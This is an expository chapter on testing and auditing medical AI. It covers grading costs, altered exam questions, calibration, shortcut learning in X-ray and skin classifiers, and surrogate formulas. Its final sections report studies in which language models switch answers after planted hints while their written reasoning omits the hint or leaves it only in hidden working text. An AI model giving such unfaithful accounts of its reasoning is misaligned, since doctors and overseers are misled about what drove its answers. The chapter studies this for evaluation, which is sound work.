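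Someone must also decide whether each answer is a failure, which for free text usually means an expert has to read it. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom et al., 2026) describes a project in which three clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements about 100 patients' hospital stays against the records. The statements came from two accounts of each patient's stay, one by a doctor and one by a model. At that rate, checking the accounts of 30,000 patients would take about 270 years of full-time work. Scoring a summary against a list of quality criteria takes only around ten minutes, but scoring 30,000 summaries would still take 5,000 hours.

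Even then, the verdicts would be uncertain. The clinicians in that project agreed on 88.5 per cent of the individual claims in the model's accounts. Fatal errors are presumably easier to agree on than small ones, but graders can still miss them. If they notice only half, finding none in $n$ cases supports a bound of $6/n$ instead of $3/n$, and the hospital needs 60,000 cases.

Developers increasingly use a second language model to grade outputs. In one study that Genovese and colleagues review, a model graded each summary in 22 seconds and agreed well with the physicians. In another, five models averaged 98 per cent accuracy when judging whether answers to patients' questions fitted the scientific consensus, but only 68 per cent when judging whether important content was missing. The lower figure is worrying for diagnosis, because a grader could overlook a model's failure to mention a clot.

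Machine graders may also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the last message in 50 medical conversations and checked whether four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, detected the gap. Machine graders approved of the model's caution in 66 to 84 per cent of a sample of 50 replies. Two independent clinicians approved of 52 and 70 per cent, so how lenient the graders were depends on which clinician's standard is right. The graders also tended to rate models from their own company more favourably, enough to change which model looked safest.

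### Altered exam questions

Multiple-choice exams take little work to grade because they come with an answer key. Models now score so highly on them that researchers have begun altering the questions to see whether the scores depend on medical reasoning or on recognizing familiar patterns.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the American medical licensing exam. A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. All six models scored lower on the altered versions, by 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from 92.6 to 83.8 per cent, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.9 to 42.6 per cent.

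Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on pattern matching. This is plausible, but no doctors took the altered exam for comparison. Rejecting every listed option may be harder than recognizing the right one, for people as well as models.

Guo and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind on 17 models, the newest being GPT-5.2. On difficult real cases from a medical journal, with the right diagnosis removed, GPT-4o chose "None of the Above" 30 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50 per cent. Otherwise they picked a wrong diagnosis. When the option was "I don't know" instead, GPT-5.2 chose it only 25 per cent of the time. This result is less damning, because a model that can tell that all the listed diagnoses are wrong does know something. But within several model families, the gap between finding a right answer and rejecting wrong ones grew with model size. A doctor who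 asks a model to choose among three suspected diseases should therefore not take its choice as evidence that the list is complete.

Other studies removed the image from questions about images. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 66 per cent correctly with the image and 38 per cent without it, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4o answered only 3 per cent correctly without the image, mostly because it refused to answer, as a patient would want. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score by another 6 points without the image but did not lower it with the image. In Afrasyab's later test on 100 MedQA questions, shuffling changed the accuracy of three of the four models by less than five points, so this sensitivity to the order of the options seems to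 be fading.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on six benchmarks when they were given no images. Medical benchmarks were the most vulnerable to being answered this way. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average, although it had never processed an X-ray. It must have inferred many of the answers from the wording of the questions, so a high score on that benchmark cannot verify that a model reads X-rays.

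*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that, without seeing the image, at least one of five models correctly answered 46 per cent of 4,751 questions. Not all the questions were medical, and the figure includes some lucky guesses.

A model that can answer without the image might still use the image when it has one. To test this, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used editing software to erase only the lesion from images. They tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models were right on 83 to 89 per cent of the images that contained a lesion, but they also reported a finding on 41 to 62 per cent of the 219 edited images. When given a plain grey image instead, no model reported a finding, and all of them asked for a better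 image, which the instructions had offered as an option.

Specialists who did not know which images had been edited still saw the finding in 16 of the 36 images from which it had been erased. On the 20 that they accepted as clear, the nine models still reported the finding 43 per cent of the time. So these newer models can notice that an image is missing, at least when the instructions make it easy, but their reports of a lesion often depend on something other than the lesion.

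Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on such edited images, after which it reported only 9.6 per cent of the erased lesions as present. But when given pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, one with a polyp and one without, it told them apart no better than before the training. A developer can thus train a model to pass a test that uses edited images without making it more reliable on ordinary ones.

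Answer keys also contain mistakes, and a benchmark cannot measure failure rates smaller than the error rate of its key. *From Small to Large* reports 107 questions that all twelve tested models got wrong. One asks about a figure that the dataset does not include, and in another the option marked correct is garbled. No clinician reviewed the 107 questions, so nobody knows how many are faulty.

### Confidence signals

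If a model's errors came with low confidence, a hospital could accept the confident answers and send the rest to a doctor. For this to work, the confidence has to mean something. A model is calibrated if, among all the answers to which it assigns confidence $c$, a share $c$ is correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 should be right. A calibrated model's confidence may still not help a doctor find its errors. A model that assigns 0.9 to every answer and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong answers have the same confidence as its right ones.

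Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, measured calibration on 172 Spanish exam questions and 52 harder diagnostic cases. They mainly studied decision models, which give a probability for each of several fixed options and write no text. On the exam, the average confidence of one such model, Jev, closely matched its accuracy of 92 to 93 per cent, and 98.5 per cent of its answers with at least 90 per cent confidence were correct. On the diagnostic cases, its average confidence was 66 per cent but its accuracy was only 50 per cent, and two of its 13 answers with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. Good calibration on one task is therefore poor evidence of good calibration on another, even within one specialty.

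GPT-6 Luna, run as a decision model, did better. On the English version of the exam, all 127 of its answers above the confidence threshold were correct. By the rule of three, the error rate among its confident answers could still be as high as 2.4 per cent. To show that this rate is within its limit of one in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 confident answers without an error. It would therefore still need extensive testing, although only of answers above the threshold.

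A free-text answer has no single probability of this kind, because the same diagnosis can appear in many different words. Semantic entropy gets round this by comparing meanings. The software asks the same question several times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{c} P(c) \ln P(c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose the model gives ten answers about the breathless man. Six name a clot in the lung (as "pulmonary embolism", "PE" or "lung clot"), three name pneumonia and one names pericarditis. Then $H$ is about 0.90, and the system could flag the case for a doctor. If all ten name pneumonia, $H$ is zero, even if he actually has a clot. Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers differ from one another, not whether they are correct, so it can't detect an error that the model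 makes every time.

Such errors are not rare. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 to diagnose a picture of a mole from a 65-year-old white man, but attached no picture. In 94 of 100 runs, the model named melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. At that rate, ten runs would all name melanoma more than half of the time. In Kelly and colleagues' test, GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2 per cent of single tries, and it would have been wrong on all four tries for 2.1 per cent of questions. Asking again would hardly ever have produced the right answer, though semantic entropy could catch some of these errors if the wrong answers differed from one another. The weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right on some tries and wrong on others for about 31 per cent of questions, so disagreement between answers is likely to be a more useful warning for weak models than for strong ones.

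Changing the question can expose errors that repeating it does not. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude declined to give a diagnosis in all 100 runs. But a tester has to think of the right change, and it may not work on every model. In a similar case about a 65-year-old woman, GPT-5.4 named the same harmless growth in 62 per cent of runs before the change and 65 per cent after it.

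## Audits that found hidden faults in medical models

A tester who treats a model as a black box has to guess which changes to the input might expose an error. Engineers who examine how a model reaches its output have more information to guide their search, and they have found faults that good test scores had hidden. Most of the models they examined were classifiers, so only some of the lessons apply to generative predictors.

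### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers at several institutions tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each finding. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

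Another program in the project learned readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

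The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without the asthma entry, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women had also received extra care, so the networks rated them as low-risk too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also linked asthma to lower risk, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

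Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, with a more accurate kind of readable model. An additive model calculates the probability of death $p$ from a sum of separate terms:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The constant $\beta_0$ sets the baseline risk. Each $f_j$ is a curve learned from the data that raises or lowers the total according to one feature, such as age. The last sum covers ten pairs of features that matter in combination. An engineer can plot every term and read off its effect.

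For an 86-year-old with asthma whose other findings add nothing, the baseline log-odds are about −2.2, a risk of 10 per cent, and the age curve adds 0.35. If the asthma term subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure), the total is −2.15 and the predicted risk is 10.4 per cent. An engineer who spots the asthma term can edit it without changing the other terms. Deleting it raises the prediction to 13.6 per cent. If she instead redraws it, with a doctor's advice, so that asthma adds 0.3, the prediction rises to 17.5 per cent.

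Being readable did not make the additive model less accurate. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly above random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843), and about level with the old neural networks. Its curves also exposed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s neural network had learned the chest pain pattern as well. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning program produced no rule about it.

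A test at another hospital would probably not have caught the asthma fault. If that hospital also sent asthmatics to intensive care, they would have survived there too, and the model's low risk scores would have looked correct. In his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is a good one for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under the usual care. It becomes dangerous only when doctors use it to decide on that care. A larger test set would not reveal the fault, because existing records cannot show what would happen if hospitals stopped giving the treatment.

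The method still depends on someone recognizing that a curve is wrong, which is easy for asthma and harder for an unfamiliar blood test. Checking the curves also gets harder as models grow. Caruana and colleagues' second model predicted hospital readmissions from 3,956 features, and they illustrated it with the main terms for three patients instead of going through all the terms.

### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

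A neural network that reads images has no curves to plot, so auditors have to infer what it responds to. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from these two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

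Even the first figure, the AUC on the combined images, was misleading. The AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined AUC was higher because 34 per cent of Mount Sinai's images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only 1 per cent of the NIH's, so a model could score well by identifying where an image came from. A rule that used only the hospital's name had an AUC of 0.861.

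Zech and colleagues then trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of images from these two sources. Heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right. But most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital, perhaps because of differences in scanners or image compression.

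To test whether the pneumonia network exploited this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had the same overall rate of pneumonia, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals differed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
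| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to do on images from other hospitals. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

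Testing on the Indiana images alone would have revealed the drop in accuracy, but the audit also found the cause. This matters for the repair, because collecting more images from the same two hospitals would not have helped. Zech and colleagues also describe a kind of shortcut that testing on images from other hospitals would not reveal. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment, and a network can learn to detect the tube. It would then score well wherever doctors use such tubes, but miss untreated patients in the emergency department who need the diagnosis.

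Several research groups trained models to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from publications and websites and negative X-rays from the NIH, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a network the same way and found that its performance fell by half at other hospitals. DeGrave (2024) reports an AUC of 0.992 on images from the original sources and 0.76 on images from elsewhere in the dissertation *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*. Nine other network designs had the same problem.

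The auditors used three methods. Heat maps, whose reliability is disputed, highlighted the lungs but also the text markers and the edges of the image. The auditors then trained a generative model to make positive X-rays look negative and negative ones look positive. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders. Finally, the auditors edited X-rays by hand to test whether such features affected the network's predictions. When they gave a negative X-ray the marker from a positive one, the network's estimate of the probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50 per cent. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Giving the positive X-ray the negative one's marker lowered its estimate only to about 99 per cent, so the network was also using other evidence.

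DeGrave cropped the images to their central part to remove the markers and retrained the network, but it did no better at other hospitals, probably because it had switched to other shortcuts. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) show in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that an image's contrast and sharpness can serve as shortcuts, and cropping removes neither. Training on positive and negative images from the same hospitals and period helped more, raising the AUC on outside images from 0.70 to 0.80, although the new training set was only a twentieth the size of the old one.

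Some shortcuts also worked on images from other hospitals. Men were more likely to be positive in both collections, and networks could predict a patient's sex from the X-ray almost perfectly. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images, and the difference was similar in both collections. Even the AUC of 0.76 may therefore overstate how well the network detected COVID-19, and DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of its performance to real signs of the disease.

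Inspection has to be systematic to find such faults. Several of the original developers had published one to three heat maps each and noticed nothing wrong. Su-In Lee, whose laboratory carried out the audit, told UW News in 2025 that the audit had shown hundreds of COVID-19 models to be wrong. The laboratory trained ten designs itself, so her claim holds only if other models built from similar data share the fault. The fault probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that doctors probably used these models rarely or never, since they had a laboratory test.

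### Editing an image until the answer changes

Heat maps work poorly for skin cancer, where a classifier may respond to the colour or texture of the whole picture. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) developed the image-editing step of the COVID-19 audit into a method of its own. They applied it to five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions, including two smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The method has five steps:

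1. The engineers train a generative model to edit photographs of skin lesions so that the classifier's score changes, while each photograph stays realistic and close to the original.
2. The generative model makes two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier scores as benign and one that it scores as malignant.
3. The team discards pairs that fail to change the classifier's answer or that contain visible editing errors.
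4. Two dermatologists examine the remaining pairs independently, without knowing which version is which. They choose the one that looks more like melanoma and describe the differences in their own words.
5. The team counts how often each difference appears and whether it goes with the benign or the malignant version.

For example, in the benign version of one mole, the pigment was lighter and more even, and the surrounding skin had fewer brown spots. The team could infer that the classifier used both features, because they had trained the generative model to change only what affected the score. An earlier version of the technique could also change irrelevant details, which would have misled the dermatologists.

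Across thousands of pairs, darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and it nearly always counted towards melanoma, as it does for dermatologists. Several classifiers also responded to the number of colours or to an irregular pigment network, which doctors look for too. But hair, skin grooves and a pink tint in the surrounding skin also influenced the scores. Scanoma misclassified one harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

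The team digitally changed the colour of 20,260 images to test the effect of the pink tint. Pinker images scored as more benign on DeepDerm, a copy of a well-known academic classifier, and as more malignant on Scanoma. A change of lamp or phone camera could therefore change the score for the same mole.

In ordinary photographs, darker skin around the lesion consistently made the classifiers more likely to predict melanoma. This could mean that they give more false alarms for people with dark skin, but the image edits could not separate the effect of skin tone from that of poor lighting. Either would be a problem, since many cameras reproduce dark skin less accurately.

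An ordinary external test had already shown that the classifiers were unreliable, since none performed satisfactorily on the one set of images that no developer had used for training. Such a test could not show that colour balance was part of the problem unless someone had recorded the lighting or thought to vary it. Once the dermatologists had identified the pink tint, anyone with image-editing software could test whether it affected a classifier, even one whose workings are secret.

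Of the classifiers, Scanoma's outputs best matched the dermatologists' views about which version of an image looked malignant, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

The method needs access to the full model, which the developers of several prominent systems refused to provide. It also relies on dermatologists, who can report only the differences they can see and describe. Newer versions use diffusion models to produce more convincing edits. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025) describes one that adds signs of disease to a picture of a healthy retina while preserving the patient's blood vessels.

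### Fitting a formula to a language model

All of these audits examined classifiers. The skin cancer audit used a generative model, but only to find out how the classifiers worked. An auditor of a closed language model has no single score to push across a threshold and no access to the weights.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* by asking models for a number and using only their inputs and outputs. They invented 20,000 patients with random values for 20 risk factors, described each patient in sentences, and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate each patient's ten-year risk of heart disease. They collected ten answers per patient from each model, then fitted a linear formula, called the surrogate, that predicts the answers from the risk factors. Its coefficients show how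 strongly each factor affects the model's estimate on average.

Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini used some factors very differently. The coefficient for waist-to-hip ratio, an established risk factor, was nine times as large for Claude as for GPT-4, and indistinguishable from zero for Gemini. Gemini also gave lower risk estimates for patients with more uric acid in their blood, although research links high uric acid to heart disease.

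The clearest fault concerned kidney function. Doctors estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product. Until 2021, the standard equation also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, a correction that medical societies have since rejected. Han and colleagues fitted an equation of the old form to the models' estimates:

$$\text{GFR} = \mu \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{S}{\alpha},1\right)^{\beta_1} \max\!\left(\frac{S}{\alpha},1\right)^{\beta_2} \gamma^{\text{age}}\, \delta^{\text{female}}\, \varepsilon^{\text{Black}}$$

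Here GFR is the filtration rate, $S$ is the creatinine level, $\alpha$ is a fixed value for each sex, and the other Greek letters are numbers to estimate. The exponents "female" and "Black" are 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. If race has no effect, $\varepsilon$ is 1. The estimate of $\varepsilon$ was 1.008 for Gemini, 1.153 for GPT-4 and 1.227 for Claude. Claude's adjustment was larger than the one in the rejected equation.

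If a white patient's estimate is 55, below the usual threshold of 60 for chronic kidney disease, Claude's coefficient would give about 67 for a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine, and a doctor could miss the disease. Earlier researchers had found that language models recommend race-based equations when asked how to estimate kidney function, and the surrogate shows how large the effect is. A hospital could also have found the effect by comparing estimates with measured kidney function separately for Black and white patients.

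A surrogate should be trusted only as far as it matches the language model's own answers. Han and colleagues support theirs partly with data on 357,113 people in Britain. The formula fitted to Claude ranked these people's risk of heart attack and stroke slightly better than a standard American calculator did, scoring 0.740 against 0.726 on a measure similar to the AUC. This result shows that the formula predicts disease, so a hospital could use the readable formula instead of the language model, but it does not show that the formula describes the language model accurately.

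The language models' estimates also differed visibly from the formulas' smooth results, clustering around certain values. The average kidney estimates were almost identical, at 111.7 for GPT-4 and 111.0 for its surrogate, but fitting a regression makes the averages agree closely even when individual predictions are poor. A surrogate is therefore better evidence of a general tendency, such as the race effect, than of why one patient received a particular estimate. Han and colleagues also use theirs to break down individual predictions, which is open to the "ersatz understanding" objection described earlier.

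The race effect may not carry over to free text either, because a doctor who asks for advice on a patient's kidneys may not ask for a number. The coefficients also do not describe today's models, since all three in the study are several generations old. Repeating the audit after an update would take fairly little work, because the auditor would need new answers but could reuse the same invented patients. The audit would still cover only the factors that the auditor includes. For example, if the patients' descriptions never mention recent surgery, the formula cannot show that a model ignores it.

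## Tests of whether an explanation is true to the model

The auditors who fitted a formula to three language models could compare its results with the models' own answers. Most explanations cannot be checked this way, because nobody has a list of the model's real reasons. Researchers instead have to change something that the explanation presents as important, or plant an influence that it should mention, and see what happens to the output.

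### Feature attribution and Shapley values

Many feature attributions rest on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperated. SHAP, the best-known software of this kind, treats the entries in a patient's record as the players and the model's prediction as the winnings. The Shapley value of entry $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

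Here $F$ is the set of all entries, $S$ is any subset without entry $i$, and $f(S)$ is the prediction when the model has only the entries in $S$. The bracket is the change in the prediction from adding entry $i$ to $S$. The fraction weights the subsets so that the result is the average change over every possible order of adding the entries.

Suppose a classifier estimates the risk of a clot in the lung from two entries, recent surgery and a fast heart rate.

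| Entries the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Recent surgery | 0.19 |
| Fast heart rate | 0.11 |
| Both | 0.31 |

Surgery raises the prediction by 0.14 if it is added first and by 0.20 if it is added after the heart rate, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.17. The heart rate raises the prediction by 0.06 if it is added first and by 0.12 if it is added after surgery, so its Shapley value is 0.09. The two values add up to 0.26, the difference between the prediction with neither feature (0.05) and the prediction with both (0.31).

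Calculating exact Shapley values requires a prediction for every subset of a record's entries. Two entries require four predictions, but 20 require more than a million, and a hospital record may contain hundreds. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, therefore makes predictions for a sample of subsets and fits a linear formula to them, giving the most weight to subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the entries. LIME also fits a linear formula to altered copies of the record, but it weights them by a rule of thumb, so its scores need not be Shapley values. Both methods must replace the entries they leave out, since most models cannot run on an incomplete record, and the scores depend on the replacement values.

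Liu, Chen and Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, want any screen that displays SHAP scores to make clear that the scores describe the model's behaviour, not the causes of disease. For example, in the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk, SHAP scores would correctly show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a hurried doctor might conclude that asthma protects people.

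### Deletion and randomisation tests

A deletion test checks whether the entries with the highest scores really influence the prediction. The tester removes them and measures how far the prediction falls, a quantity known as comprehensiveness. The tester then puts them back, removes the low-scoring entries instead, and measures the fall again, which gives the sufficiency. If $R$ is the set of high-scoring entries in a record $x$, then

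$$C = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad S = f(x) - f(R)$$

A faithful attribution has a high $C$ and a low $S$. For example, if removing the high-scoring entries lowers a prediction from 0.31 to 0.06, $C$ is 0.25. If removing the other entries instead lowers it only to 0.29, $S$ is 0.02.

Removing several entries together partly avoids the problem of redundant findings described earlier. If surgery and a fast heart rate were each enough to raise the predicted risk to 0.31, removing only one would not change the prediction, although each would have a Shapley value of 0.13. Removing both would reveal their influence. But deletion creates records unlike any in the training data, such as an intensive care patient with no blood pressure readings, and the prediction may change simply because the record is unusual.

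A randomisation test replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and recalculates the attribution. This erases what the model learned about clots, so the scores should change a great deal. If a heat map still highlights the same patch of lung, it probably reflects the edges and contrasts in the image more than anything the model learned. A related check compares an attribution method with one that highlights entries at random, which any useful method should beat.

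In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared six explanation methods with random highlighting. They trained three neural networks on American hospital records to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), giving nine combinations of network and task. They applied the methods to about 1,000 randomly chosen cases per task and scored each method by $C \times (1 - S)$. One method works only on networks with attention, a mechanism that combines information from different parts of the input, so it was tested on six of the nine combinations.

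| Method | How it calculates the scores | Beat random highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | Combines attention with the effect of small changes on the output | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | Moves each entry gradually from a neutral value to the patient's and adds up the effects | 9 of 9 |
| KernelSHAP | Estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | Adjusts the effects of small changes for the way attention redistributes influence | 7 of 9 |
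| DeepLIFT | Traces differences from a neutral input back through the layers | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | Fits a linear formula to altered copies of the record | 6 of 9 |

Fan and colleagues call the last three methods in the table unreliable. Six wins out of nine is a poor result, because a method no better than random highlighting would win at least six of nine independent comparisons about a quarter of the time. DeepLIFT's three losses all involved networks with attention, where later parts of the network can compensate for a change in an earlier part and hide the earlier part's influence.

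They also advise against KernelSHAP and LIME because both are slow. Explaining all 137,778 cases in the mortality data would take an estimated 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36 per cent faster than LIME, and the Chefer method was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. The slowness of KernelSHAP and LIME is a serious obstacle for an auditor who wants to examine a whole population, but much less so for a doctor, since even KernelSHAP would take an estimated eight seconds or so per patient.

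The recommendation is also hard for a hospital to follow if it uses a closed commercial model, because Integrated Gradients and the Chefer method need access to the network's internal calculations. KernelSHAP and LIME need only inputs and outputs. KernelSHAP is clearly better than LIME on this evidence, although Integrated Gradients beat KernelSHAP in seven of the nine comparisons.

All of these networks were classifiers. Mesinovic and colleagues argue that attribution methods fail on language models because the models are too complex and can return a different output each time. An engineer can partly solve the second problem by attributing the probability of a single token, such as "pneumonia" after "The most likely diagnosis is". But a model that writes out its reasoning may already have written "pneumonia" hundreds of tokens earlier. The attribution would then give its highest scores to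 the model's own text, without showing what in the patient's record led to that text. The ranking of methods may also differ for language models. GIM's designers built it for these models, and Fan and colleagues note that it does better on them.

### Planting a hint to test written reasoning

Written reasoning comes as sentences instead of scores, and researchers most often test it with a planted hint. The test has four steps:

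1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without help.
2. The researchers ask again, with a hint that points to a different option. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours that option.
3. They keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. They count how often the reasoning behind these answers mentions the hint.

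If the hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of them, the faithfulness rate is 25 per cent. The rate covers only changed answers because omitting a hint that had no effect leaves out nothing important. Random sampling can still cause a few of the changes, so the test is least likely to underestimate faithfulness when the hint has a strong effect.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a faithfulness rate of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) uses these figures as a baseline and adds that the unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning. A detailed explanation is therefore no more likely to be faithful than a brief one.

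Young repeated the test on 12 models with open weights, most of them newer, using 498 questions on science and other academic subjects. The share of hints mentioned in a model's reasoning ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. Across the models, the reasoning mentioned only 35.5 per cent of the hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9 per cent of those in which someone suggested an answer, the kind most like a referral letter that names a suspected disease.

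Small differences between these rates mean little, because classifiers disagree about what counts as mentioning a hint. Three classifiers applied to the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For suggested answers, their agreement was sometimes barely better than chance. This disagreement is too small to explain the gap between 40 and 90 per cent, so some models' reasoning seems much more informative than others'.

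Which text the doctor can read also matters. Reasoning models first produce a long working text and then a shorter answer, and many products hide or summarize the working text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4 per cent, only the working text mentioned the hint, and in 11.8 per cent neither text did. A doctor who read only the final answers would have learnt of the hint in about a third of cases.

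### Hints and missing evidence in medical questions

MedOmni-45°, a 2025 benchmark, applied the test to medicine with seven kinds of hint. It measured whether the reasoning mentioned misleading hints, whether the model resisted them and how accurate the answers were. According to a summary by Afolabi and colleagues, no model did well on both safety and performance.

In their own experiment with 100 exam questions, wrong hints swayed all three models. The experiment relied on the explanations the models returned, which may partly explain why ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. The models' hidden working text could have mentioned it more often, but a doctor who cannot read that text either would still rarely see the hint mentioned.

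The experiment also included correct hints, which raised the models' accuracy to 99 or 100 per cent. Even a correct hint creates a problem for anyone who wants a second opinion. If the ward doctor has written "probable pneumonia" in the notes, and the model reads them and returns "pneumonia" with a fluent medical argument, a colleague will see two opinions in agreement, but the model may only have copied the doctor's. Models may be especially likely to leave helpful hints unmentioned. In a logic-puzzle experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

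*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to how researchers interpret such results, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead the model to write an argument about the patient's fever, and that argument might then produce the answer "pneumonia" even though it never mentions the hint. The objection is good, because the hint test detects an omission but cannot show that the stated reasons had no effect. The omission still matters to the doctor, though, who would trust the answer less if she knew that it had started with a suggestion in a letter.

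Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons affect its answer by removing the evidence those reasons cite. Afolabi and colleagues asked the three models for up to five reasons per answer, each with a phrase copied from the question. They then blanked out one phrase at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10 per cent of the removals changed the answer, which they say is consistent with the models producing the reasons after choosing the answer.

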